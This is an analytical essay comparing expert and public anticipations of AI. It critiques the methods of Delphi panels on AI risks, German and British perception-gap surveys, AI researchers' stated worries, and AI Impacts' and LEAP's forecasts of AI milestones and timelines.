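Gruetzemacher and colleagues also compared the game with what later happened, which is rare for such an exercise. They had made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, partly to surprise the players. By 2024, they found that this faster pace had been more accurate than their own estimates. But they had given the leading roles to large companies and had not foreseen how much small start-ups would achieve, nor had they specifically anticipated the sudden success of ChatGPT.

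This comparison was informal, with no score and no questions fixed in advance. The designers made the correct guess about speed before anybody played, so it does not show that playing the game improves anticipation. It may be better evidence about the estimates of people who study AI, which were too slow in this case.

### A Delphi panel on 24 risks

Delphi panels let people learn from each other without meeting. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. Some experts were invited and others volunteered, and accepting volunteers may have attracted people who were especially worried.

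In the first round, in September 2025, each expert rated the risks they knew about. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could explain their reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments, and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

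"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts considered one future in which nobody takes additional measures against AI risks and one with "pragmatic" measures. These are the five risks they rated as most severe:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
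|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order means little. The estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least $1-0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. The study warns against this calculation because one event could cause several of the catastrophes. The risks also overlap, since an AI that helps somebody build a weapon could count under both of the first two.

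A Delphi study is meant to show whether experts converge, but the researchers set no threshold for consensus on these probabilities. They report that experts differed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. When all 272 experts chose up to three main concerns, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. If every expert had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them.

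The researchers did apply a consensus rule to the questions of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Consensus required at least 90% of the answers to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% (50% in the supplement) to match it exactly. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable".

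*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a sign that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but the rule explains part of the difference. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the group is already close to the required 60%. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this, because the answers can spread in both directions.

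### Evidence or conformity?

When experts' answers converge, the experts may have learned something or only followed the majority. Anonymity does not rule out conformity, because panel members can still see what most of the others think. A chart of the answers shows the majority view more clearly than the reasons for it.

Some experts disagreed with the majority in their comments. One was surprised that so few others saw a high risk of toxic content in arts and entertainment, and linked to a news investigation of a company's chatbot guidelines. Another dismissed the common argument that bias comes from developers' choices as "hand-waving". A Delphi should work this way, with members sharing evidence the others may not have seen. But the researchers selected comments for publication partly for clarity and variety, so the published comments don't show how often anyone was persuaded.

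Several parts of the procedure could also have affected convergence. The survey filled in each expert's previous answers, which makes it easy to leave them unchanged. If the 58 people who dropped out disagreed with the rest, the panel would look more united without anyone changing their mind. A language model summarised the comments, and its wording might have influenced everyone who read the summaries, although the original comments were available below.

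The study's data are public, so it should be possible to check some of this. One test would be whether experts moved just as far towards the median on questions where nobody had given a reason. If they did, conformity would be the more likely explanation.

A *policy Delphi* avoids pressure to agree by looking for disagreement. A policymaker may learn more from a well-explained disagreement than from a median view that few people hold. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 29 European experts rated statements about AI governance in two rounds in mid-2024. The first round was meant to find the issues they disagreed on most, such as citizen participation and gaps in EU rules.

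### Does discussion improve anticipation?

| Study | Comparison with people who did not discuss | Change measured | Checked against events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager clone workshop | None in the procedure | None in the procedure | No |
| AI glasses poll | Yes, a control group that only completed surveys | Opinions before and after | No, it asked for preferences |
| Intelligence Rising | None | Facilitators' impressions | Informally, by the designers |
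| Delphi panel on 24 risks | None | Ratings could change over three rounds | Not yet, the period ends in 2030 |

None of these studies shows that discussion makes anticipation more accurate. Only the poll has a control group, and it didn't measure accuracy. The Delphi probabilities are forecasts, but some will be hard to score. Researchers can count deaths and financial losses in 2030, though it may be unclear whether AI caused them, and there is no clear rule for deciding whether a "civilizational-scale" harm to democracy has occurred.

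Two experiments described earlier provide better evidence. The healthcare study by Zhao and colleagues supports the claim that discussion broadens anticipation, although the short stories that participants discussed may explain part of the effect. The 1971 Delphi experiment with computing staff and naval personnel is a reason for caution, because repeated rounds helped only on questions within the panels' own fields.

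Discussion can help a group if one member knows the answer and can explain it, but there may be no such person for questions about AI that span several fields. The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a more direct test of whether discussion helps, because its participants tried to persuade each other and also gave probabilities that others could later score.

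## Experts and the public answer the same questions about AI's effects

Few of the studies so far gave lay people and experts the same task. Barnett and Diakopoulos compared their crowd workers' responses with a taxonomy, and Kieslich and colleagues gave each group of story writers its own main character. A survey can give both groups the same statements or lists, which makes differences in their answers easier to interpret. The results still depend on who responds and when.

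### Seventy-one statements about AI in ten years

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 statements that begin "In 10 years, AI…" and end with phrases such as "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. *AI & Society* published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

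Participants answered on a six-point scale with no neutral middle. For likelihood, the scale ran from "will not happen" to "will happen". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%. An average of −20% means that the typical answer was just on the "will not happen" side of the middle. It can't be converted into a probability, such as a 40% chance.

A panel company recruited the public sample to resemble the German population in age, gender, social status and region. For the expert sample, the researchers wrote to about 450 people from their own networks and from recent AI publications, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Experts needed at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field. These criteria were loose, and half of the experts had published five papers or fewer. Most of the experts (77) lived in Germany. The experts were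 younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 against 51, and 78% of them were men, compared with 48% of the public. The comparison does not adjust for these differences, so part of the apparent effect of expertise may come from age or gender.

| Average over all statements | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2% | +12.7% |
| Personal risk | +19.3% | +34.7% |
| Benefit | +15.3% | −5.2% |
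| Overall value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

Experts expected more to happen than the public did, saw less risk and more benefit, and judged the developments less negatively. Whether each average is positive or negative means little, because that depends on how many grim statements the researchers included, so the differences between the groups are more informative.

### Where expectations differ most

Across the 71 statements, the two groups' likelihood ratings had a correlation of 0.734, so they broadly agreed about which developments were more likely. Some agreement was easy to reach because the statements range from criminals misusing AI to AI destroying humanity. The correlation for overall value was higher, at 0.855, so the groups agreed more about how good or bad the developments would be than about how likely they were.

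The public's average ratings varied less from statement to statement than the experts' did, with a standard deviation of 29 points against 39, calculated from the published averages. Brauner and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that experts have a more differentiated view. Chance explains only about 1.5 points of the 10-point difference, even though small groups give more erratic averages and only about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public.

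The narrower spread of the public's ratings could account for some of the largest gaps. A group that avoids the ends of the scale will rate the experts' least likely statements higher than the experts do, and their most likely statements lower, even if it has no particular opinion about any of them. The last column below, which is not from the study, therefore shows what the public's rating would be if it followed the general relationship between the two groups' ratings.

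| In ten years, AI… | Experts | Public | Public, if it followed the general pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76% | −20% | −43% |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22% | +26% | −13% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24% | +18% | −14% |
| has its own consciousness | −52% | −11% | −30% |
| creates many jobs | +16% | −31% | +8% |
| is humorous | +44% | −18% | +23% |
| prefers certain groups of people | +67% | +13% | +36% |
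| improves our health | +69% | +20% | +37% |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | +87% | +39% | +47% |

The gap on health is 50 points, but the general pattern accounts for about two thirds of it. The public was mildly positive about AI and health, as it was about most things it expected. Loneliness, loss of control and jobs stand out more because the groups were on opposite sides of the midpoint on all three, and the public was much gloomier than the pattern would suggest. The worry about loneliness also appears in responses to the statement that AI will help us have better relationships, with experts at 0% and the public at −46%.

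Experts rated 50 of the 71 statements more likely than the public did, including some unpleasant ones. They were much more confident that AI would favour certain groups of people, that criminals would misuse it (+91% against +68%) and that it would know people's secrets (+53% against +18%). Few participants in *Particip-AI* wrote about bias, and the public in the German survey also seems to have thought less about it than the experts had. The public rated the other 21 statements more likely, including most of those about AI surpassing humans or escaping their control. For example, "is more intelligent than humans" scored +18% among the public and −6% among experts.

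Nobody can tell yet which group was more accurate, because the ten years end in the mid-2030s. Many of the statements, such as "divides society", also have no rule for deciding whether they came true. Roughly half of the gaps between the groups could be due to chance, given the number of experts per statement.

### The odd ratings for the end of humanity

Other ratings of the statement "destroys humanity" are a reason for caution about the most striking result, the public's −20% compared with the experts' −76%. When asked whether it would be positive or negative if AI destroyed humanity, the public's average was −43% and the experts' was −81%, though anyone who took the statement literally would presumably choose the most negative option. According to the study's text, the public was more negative than experts about this statement and two similar ones, on social division and on AI seeing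 humans as a threat, but its table shows the opposite for all three.

Some members of the public may have answered carelessly, or with a milder event in mind. The researchers removed people who failed an attention check or finished in less than a third of the typical time. Still, the median participant took 9.8 minutes to give at least 75 ratings, which is less than eight seconds each. Careless answers would pull every average towards the middle, making the public look both less alarmed by extinction and more inclined to expect it.

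Another oddity in the risk ratings is that both groups gave "destroys humanity" a lower personal risk (+31% from experts and +42% from the public) than "knows everything about me" (+74% and +61%). Participants probably considered how likely each development was as well as how bad it would be, so the question about risk partly repeats the question about likelihood.

### How each group weighs risk against benefit

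Brauner and colleagues also examined how participants arrived at an overall verdict. They averaged each person's ratings and fitted an equation for each group that predicts a person's overall value $V$ from the perceived risk $R$ and benefit $B$:

$$V_{\text{experts}} = -0.10 - 0.20R + 0.62B$$

$$V_{\text{public}} = -0.04 - 0.36R + 0.70B$$

Risk, benefit and value are all measured from −1 to 1. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk toward value among experts, and about twice as much among the public. Risk and benefit together explained 82% of the differences in value between members of the public, but only 55% of those between experts. The researchers suggest that familiarity with AI may make experts less sensitive to its risks.

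The public weighed risk and benefit differently from the experts, but it judged AI more harshly because it saw more risk and less benefit. Putting the experts' average ratings of risk (0.19) and benefit (0.15) into the public's equation gives about 0, slightly more positive than the experts' own overall judgment of −0.04, compared with the public's average of −0.20. Changing how people weigh the two would therefore do little to close the gap.

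The size of the difference between the two groups' weights is also uncertain. The equations above compare people, testing whether those who see more risk also judge AI more negatively. In an appendix, the researchers instead compare statements, testing whether developments rated as riskier are also judged more negatively. There the weight of risk is almost the same in both groups, −0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public, while benefit counts somewhat more for experts. One possible reason the two analyses differ is that a member of the public who generally dislikes AI will give it high risk, low benefit and low value, so the three ratings move together whether or not the person weighs risk and benefit.

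Experts and the public rated some outcomes very differently. Experts thought it would be good if AI decided on medical treatments (+39%) and flew aeroplanes without help (+44%), while the public thought both would be bad (−15% and −7%). Experts were roughly neutral about AI that "destroys many jobs" (+3%), which the public rated as clearly bad (−34%). But experts disliked AI supervising people's behaviour in public (−51%) more than the public did (−22%).

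### People who see both high risk and high benefit

In a 2025 study, Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted people into types by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. This separates moderates from people who see both great danger and great promise, which an average can't do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of each type among its 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public.

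| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risk and high benefit) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The labels suggest that sceptics see high risk and little benefit, and that positive people see the reverse. If so, about half of each group saw high risk (50% of scientists and 47% of the public), but 62% of scientists saw high benefit, compared with 26% of the public. An earlier version of the work, in Bao's *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also concludes that the two groups perceive similar levels of risk but differ over benefits.

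The German results partly match the American ones. Members of the German public who saw more risk usually saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, but the link was weaker among experts, at −0.30. Experts in both countries seem more willing than the public to regard AI as both dangerous and useful. Unlike the American scientists, however, the German experts saw less risk than the public did.

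The surveys asked different questions, and the American one probably predates ChatGPT, since Bao defended the dissertation in July 2022. Opinions may well have changed since then, so the shares in the table are more useful for comparing the groups than for describing what either group thinks now. An earlier paper by Bao, Krause and colleagues, *Whose AI?*, sorted a sample of 2,700 Americans in the same way, by perceived risk and benefit.

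### Researchers and the British public choose from the same list

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, wanted to know whether AI researchers at large share the views of the few prominent people who dominate public debate. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 randomly selected people who had written or co-written recent AI papers, and received 4,260 usable responses. They counted all of these people as researchers, including social scientists who study AI. The respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States and 11% in the United Kingdom. About 77% were at universities or research organisations.

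Some of the questions came from surveys of the British public, mostly from 2023, so the team could compare the experts' answers with the public's without surveying the public again.

| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | less than 1% | 36% |
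| Top three harms, chosen from a list | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime | The same three |
| Fourth harm | Less social interaction | Worse customer service |

The team had expected researchers to differ markedly from the public, but on harms they did not. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* reports a similar result from the United States, where both the public and a group of experts put privacy first among the areas that AI would affect for the worse by 2040. The experts were not a scientific sample. Respondents are also more likely to agree when they tick boxes than when they write their own answers. The three top harms that both groups shared on the British list were already in the news, and a list can't reveal a harm that only one group would have thought of.

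Experts and the public differ greatly over AI's benefits, but the 36% of the public who saw no positive impact may not all oppose AI. Only 28% of the public said that the risks outweigh the benefits. If both figures come from the same respondents, at least 8% of the public saw no positive impact but did not think AI does more harm than good. Some of them may have had no opinion or expected AI to make little difference.

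"Don't know" answers can make experts and the public appear to disagree. Asked when companies may train AI on other people's texts and images, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry said only with the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37% of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with only 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, a little under half of each group chose explicit permission.

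The British public also cared more than researchers did about AI systems explaining their decisions, but Barnett and Diakopoulos's crowd workers never complained that an algorithm was impossible to understand. Lay people may not think of this problem unprompted but still consider it important once somebody describes it, so a topic's absence from a list of anticipations is weak evidence that people don't care about it.

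Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, made a similar comparison between Americans and 1,013 AI experts, avoiding the mismatch between a worldwide sample of researchers and a national sample of the public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Pew's experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. In the London survey, two thirds of the researchers also wanted the people who create AI systems to be held responsible for their effects.

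### Could the wrong researchers have answered?

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but about 4% of the people invited gave usable responses. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the leader of a rival survey, criticizes the study for this, for excluding about 20% of completed questionnaires, and for not reporting any attempt to measure how respondents differed from nonrespondents.

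Non-response matters more for some results than for others. Suppose 36% of all AI researchers saw no positive impact, the same share as the British public. For only 1% of respondents to hold that view, researchers who held it would have to be about 56 times less likely to respond than their colleagues, which is not believable. However, non-response could easily change the order of closely ranked worries, such as misinformation and jobs, which are less than two percentage points apart.

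The mismatch in countries seems a smaller problem, because the team found no substantial differences between researchers in the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The mismatch in dates is harder to check. The public answered in 2023, when many people had only just heard of chatbots, and up to a year before the researchers did.

None of these surveys can show why AI researchers expect more benefit from AI than the public does. The gap may come from what researchers know or from their wish to think well of their own work. It may also come from who becomes a researcher, since people who expect nothing good from AI seldom make it their career. Following students from before their first AI course until some years later could help separate these causes by showing whether their views change or the sceptics leave.

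### The one thing that worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers in the respondents' own words. One researcher read a tenth of them and drafted a set of categories. The team revised the set, then sorted all the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

| Greatest worry | Share of researchers |
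|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Opaque "black box" systems | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Energy and other resources | 1.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |

Lay people would be unlikely to name public misunderstanding or hype as worries, but the researchers' answers otherwise resemble those of the lay participants described earlier. Mun and colleagues' participants said less about AI's environmental harms than experts who wrote full lists. When researchers had to name a single worry, at most 2.7% mentioned energy or the environment, so the length of the answer seems to matter as much as who gives it.

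The 3% figure for existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, received the most attention. The team calls it a "corrective" to a focus on speculative long-term dangers. But how common a worry appears depends on how finely the coders divide it. They counted the related categories "alignment and control", "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "human disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though some answers may count more than once and not everyone who mentioned advanced AI had catastrophe in mind. Karanam, who did most of the coding, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

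Researchers' main worries also varied with their beliefs about the future. Among those who thought that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever a human mind can) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%.

### A small worry and a large probability

Other surveys of AI researchers seem to have produced different results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5% or 10% probability, depending on the question's wording, that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

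These results are compatible because a person's greatest worry depends on how likely something is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and how much the person thinks about it. A hundred researchers could all give extinction a 5% chance but find it more pressing that false videos will swing an election, which they all think is 80% likely. None of them would name extinction as their greatest worry, even though their median probability for it would be 5%. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance, on the other hand, may worry about it most because so much is at stake. Asking only for the greatest worry also misses people's second-greatest worries.

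MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results of a Delphi panel on 24 risks, which answered both kinds of question and showed the same pattern. The panel gave most of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only about a quarter of its members placed even the most common concern in their top three.

It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 3% that researchers consider extinction very unlikely, or from the 5% that they think about it a great deal. A government that wants to know which problems researchers would like it to work on first should look at their worries, while one deciding whether to prepare for a disaster at all needs some idea of its probability.

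### The dispute over asking experts for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues do not consider the two kinds of survey equally useful. They object that asking AI researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, when their expertise is in building and studying present systems. In their view, the resulting numbers hide how uncertain researchers are and how much they differ. The question also specifies the danger in advance, so respondents who think about risk in other terms cannot say so. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. Karanam describes an alternative view, in which expert answers are valuable because they show what concerns people close to the technology, rather than because they predict the future.

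Katja Grace, who leads the probability survey, gives two main reasons for asking anyway. The first is that the answers disprove a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The second is that every AI policy rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. Grace argues that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision.

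The first reason holds even if the numbers are inaccurate, as long as the people who answered are not unusually worried. AI Impacts has better evidence on this than most surveys. It described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, offered respondents $50, and got responses from 15% of the researchers it contacted. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so an influx of people who were already very worried cannot have produced the result.

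The second reason needs more support, because it assumes that AI researchers guess better than other people, and expertise in a technology may not help much in predicting its effects. Grace concedes that the forecasts are rough, that they change with the wording of the question, and that it is unclear what disasters respondents have in mind. In one experiment by other researchers, people first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that this effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more reliable. That is fair, but nobody has shown that the 5% is reliable either.

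The objection that numbers hide disagreement is weaker. A median does hide it, but the full set of answers shows how widely researchers differ, and more precisely than a list of worries does. The London survey did include a prediction, that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, with which 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The prediction had no date, definition or probability attached, so no later event could show that the 24% were right.

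A survey could ask a random half of the same sample for percentages and the other half for answers in the form "1 in X". If the answers again differed by a factor of thousands or more, the 5% would reflect the question format more than the risk from AI. If the survey also asked for forecasts of nearer events, with clear rules for resolving them, the results would show within a few years whether the researchers who gave high probabilities of disaster were better or worse forecasters than the rest.

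## AI researchers predict when machines will match people

AI researchers also predict dates for AI achievements in the survey that produced the 5% median for human extinction, and one of those dates has already proved too late. The latest round took place in December 2024. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But they expected some achievements to take decades. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

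Todd also reports that OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The problem asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The apparent solution came about 28 years before the researchers' median date. How bad a miss that is depends on what the survey asks and how it combines hundreds of answers into one date.

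### From individual answers to one date

AI Impacts selects respondents by where they publish. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at five large AI conferences or in one journal. The earlier surveys covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Selecting by publication stops the organisers from picking people whose views they like, but it also means that a student who co-wrote one paper counts as an expert.

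| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The organisers ask about dates in two ways. A random half of the respondents give the probability that AI will reach a milestone within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half give the year by which they think the probability will be 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each person supplies three points, and the analysts draw a smooth curve through them, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. They then average everyone's curves:

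$$F(t)=\frac{F_1(t)+F_2(t)+\dots+F_n(t)}{n}$$

Here $F_1(t)$ is the first person's probability that AI will reach the milestone within $t$ years, and $n$ is the number of people. The 50% date is the year in which the average curve $F$ crosses 50%. It may differ from the date a typical respondent would give.

Suppose five researchers each estimate when the chance that machines match people will reach 50%, and their answers are 10, 15, 20, 100 and 200 years from now. If each forecast follows the simplest gamma curve, $1-2^{-t/m}$, where $m$ is that researcher's answer, the average of the five curves crosses 50% after about 29 years. That is a fair summary of the answers, but so are their median, 20 years, and their mean, 69 years.

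The 2016 survey shows a similar difference in real data. The median answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put a 50% chance of full automation of labour 100 years ahead, in 2116, while the average curve reaches 50% in 2136. Some of that 20-year gap may come from how the question was asked, since the median answers presumably come only from people who had to name a year.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the surveys and examined the two steps, fitting the curves and combining them, both of which require judgement. Somebody who gives a 40% chance within 50 years, for example, has not said when the chance will reach 50%, so that date depends on the curve the analyst chose. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view of a researcher who thinks machines may never manage the task.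 These choices matter most for distant dates, where few answers constrain the curve. The code for the new analysis is public, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so sceptics can try their own methods.

### 2047 or 2116?

The largest difference in the 2023 results is between the answers to two questions that seem nearly the same. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

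An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. But researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they list several possibilities:

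- Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that no major disruption interrupts science.
- Respondents who date the automation of all occupations first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that they think will be among the last to go. Thinking through hard cases may push their dates back.
- The word "task" may bring computer work to mind, and "occupation" physical work.
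- Some respondents may have answered when employers will actually replace people, despite the instruction.

The first explanation seems too weak to account for most of the gap, unless researchers consider a collapse of science very likely. The others are all plausible framing effects.

Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked to name a probability or a year. For tasks, people who named a year put the 50% point 17 years ahead, while those who named a probability put it 34 years ahead. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

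They also estimated the date indirectly. They asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and assumed that it would continue at the same average speed. Most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, so allowing for acceleration would make this estimate earlier still. One survey therefore supports all of these dates:

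| What the 2023 survey asked | Years ahead | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, naming a year | 17 | 2040 |
| Progress so far in the respondent's own area, extended | 19 | 2042 |
| Every task, both forms combined | 24 | 2047 |
| Every task, naming a probability | 34 | 2057 |
| Every occupation, both forms combined | 93 | 2116 |

A newspaper could correctly cite the survey for either the first date or the last as the year in which AI researchers expect machines to match people. A date from such a survey means little unless the article also gives the milestone and the form of the question.

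The gap between the forecasts also depends on the probability attached to the date. At 10%, they are only ten years apart, with 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The forecasts therefore give a fairly consistent answer about how soon to have emergency plans ready, but not about whether today's schoolchildren will have jobs at 50.

Individual forecasts also differ more than the averages show, and perhaps more than researchers realise. When the organisers asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected this to happen 11 years earlier than the others did.

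### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Changes over time are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, because the organisers kept the wording almost the same. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the 50% date for tasks moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. In both cases the remaining time fell by a little over a third, from about 38 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 years to 93 for occupations.

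The larger pool of conferences did not cause the shift, since respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Grace and colleagues found both shifts statistically significant among respondents who had to name a year, so chance is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between the surveys.

Expectations had barely moved before that. The forecast date for tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) describes a late-2019 survey by another team that also found 2060 for a similar milestone. Research may have advanced about as researchers expected in those years, or they may have paid too little attention to it until a product made it obvious. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, but the forecast date then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months,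 so the 2022 forecast was not a firm basis for a long-term plan.

Forecasts for single tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. A smaller shift is natural, because a task that researchers already expected in five years cannot come 13 years closer. Some dates still moved a lot. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that the date for an AI-written bestseller moved from about 2038 to about 2030.

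### A Millennium Prize Problem falls early

In 2023 researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, and expected solving long-standing open problems in mathematics to take the longest. Grace and colleagues report that researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 27 years, by 2050, and a 50% chance of proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish within 22 years. The 2024 median for open problems was slightly later, at about 2054, even though the report is subtitled "sooner than we thought". The analysts may have combined the answers differently, so the four-year difference does not show that researchers became more pessimistic about mathematics.

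The survey counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the task became feasible no later than September 2026, and possibly some months earlier, so the forecast was wrong by at least 28 years.

However, a 50% date still leaves some chance that the event happens earlier. On the simple curve used in the example above, a forecaster whose 50% point is 30 years away gives the event about a 4% chance of happening in the first two years, so one surprise can't prove that the forecasts were badly made. But AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, according to Todd. These successes all reflect the same improvement in AI's mathematical ability, so they add less evidence than hundreds of independent successes would, but they do rule out that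 AI got lucky on one unusually easy problem.

Another group of experts, who had later information, did somewhat better. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to do so. The median expert gave a probability of 60% for 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the probabilities for earlier dates.

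The table below compares them with a crude alternative, which assumes that solutions keep arriving at their past average pace. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prize, so the chance of at least one solution within $t$ years would be $1-e^{-t/25}$. The calculations in the last two columns do not come from LEAP, and they count to the end of each year. The squared errors treat Navier–Stokes as solved.

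| By | Median expert | Chance of any solution at the old pace | Expert's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% | 0.16 |

The match in the first two rows may be a coincidence, since a pace based on one solution is very uncertain. It still gives an idea of how little the median expert expected from AI before 2030. Assuming that the problems would be solved no faster than before, and that AI would help with whichever one was solved next, would have given the same numbers. The three squared errors all come from one event, so they amount to a single miss.

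Experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the most confident tenth gave 95% or more and the least confident tenth gave 10% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers as experts, so this question is little help in judging which group anticipates AI better.

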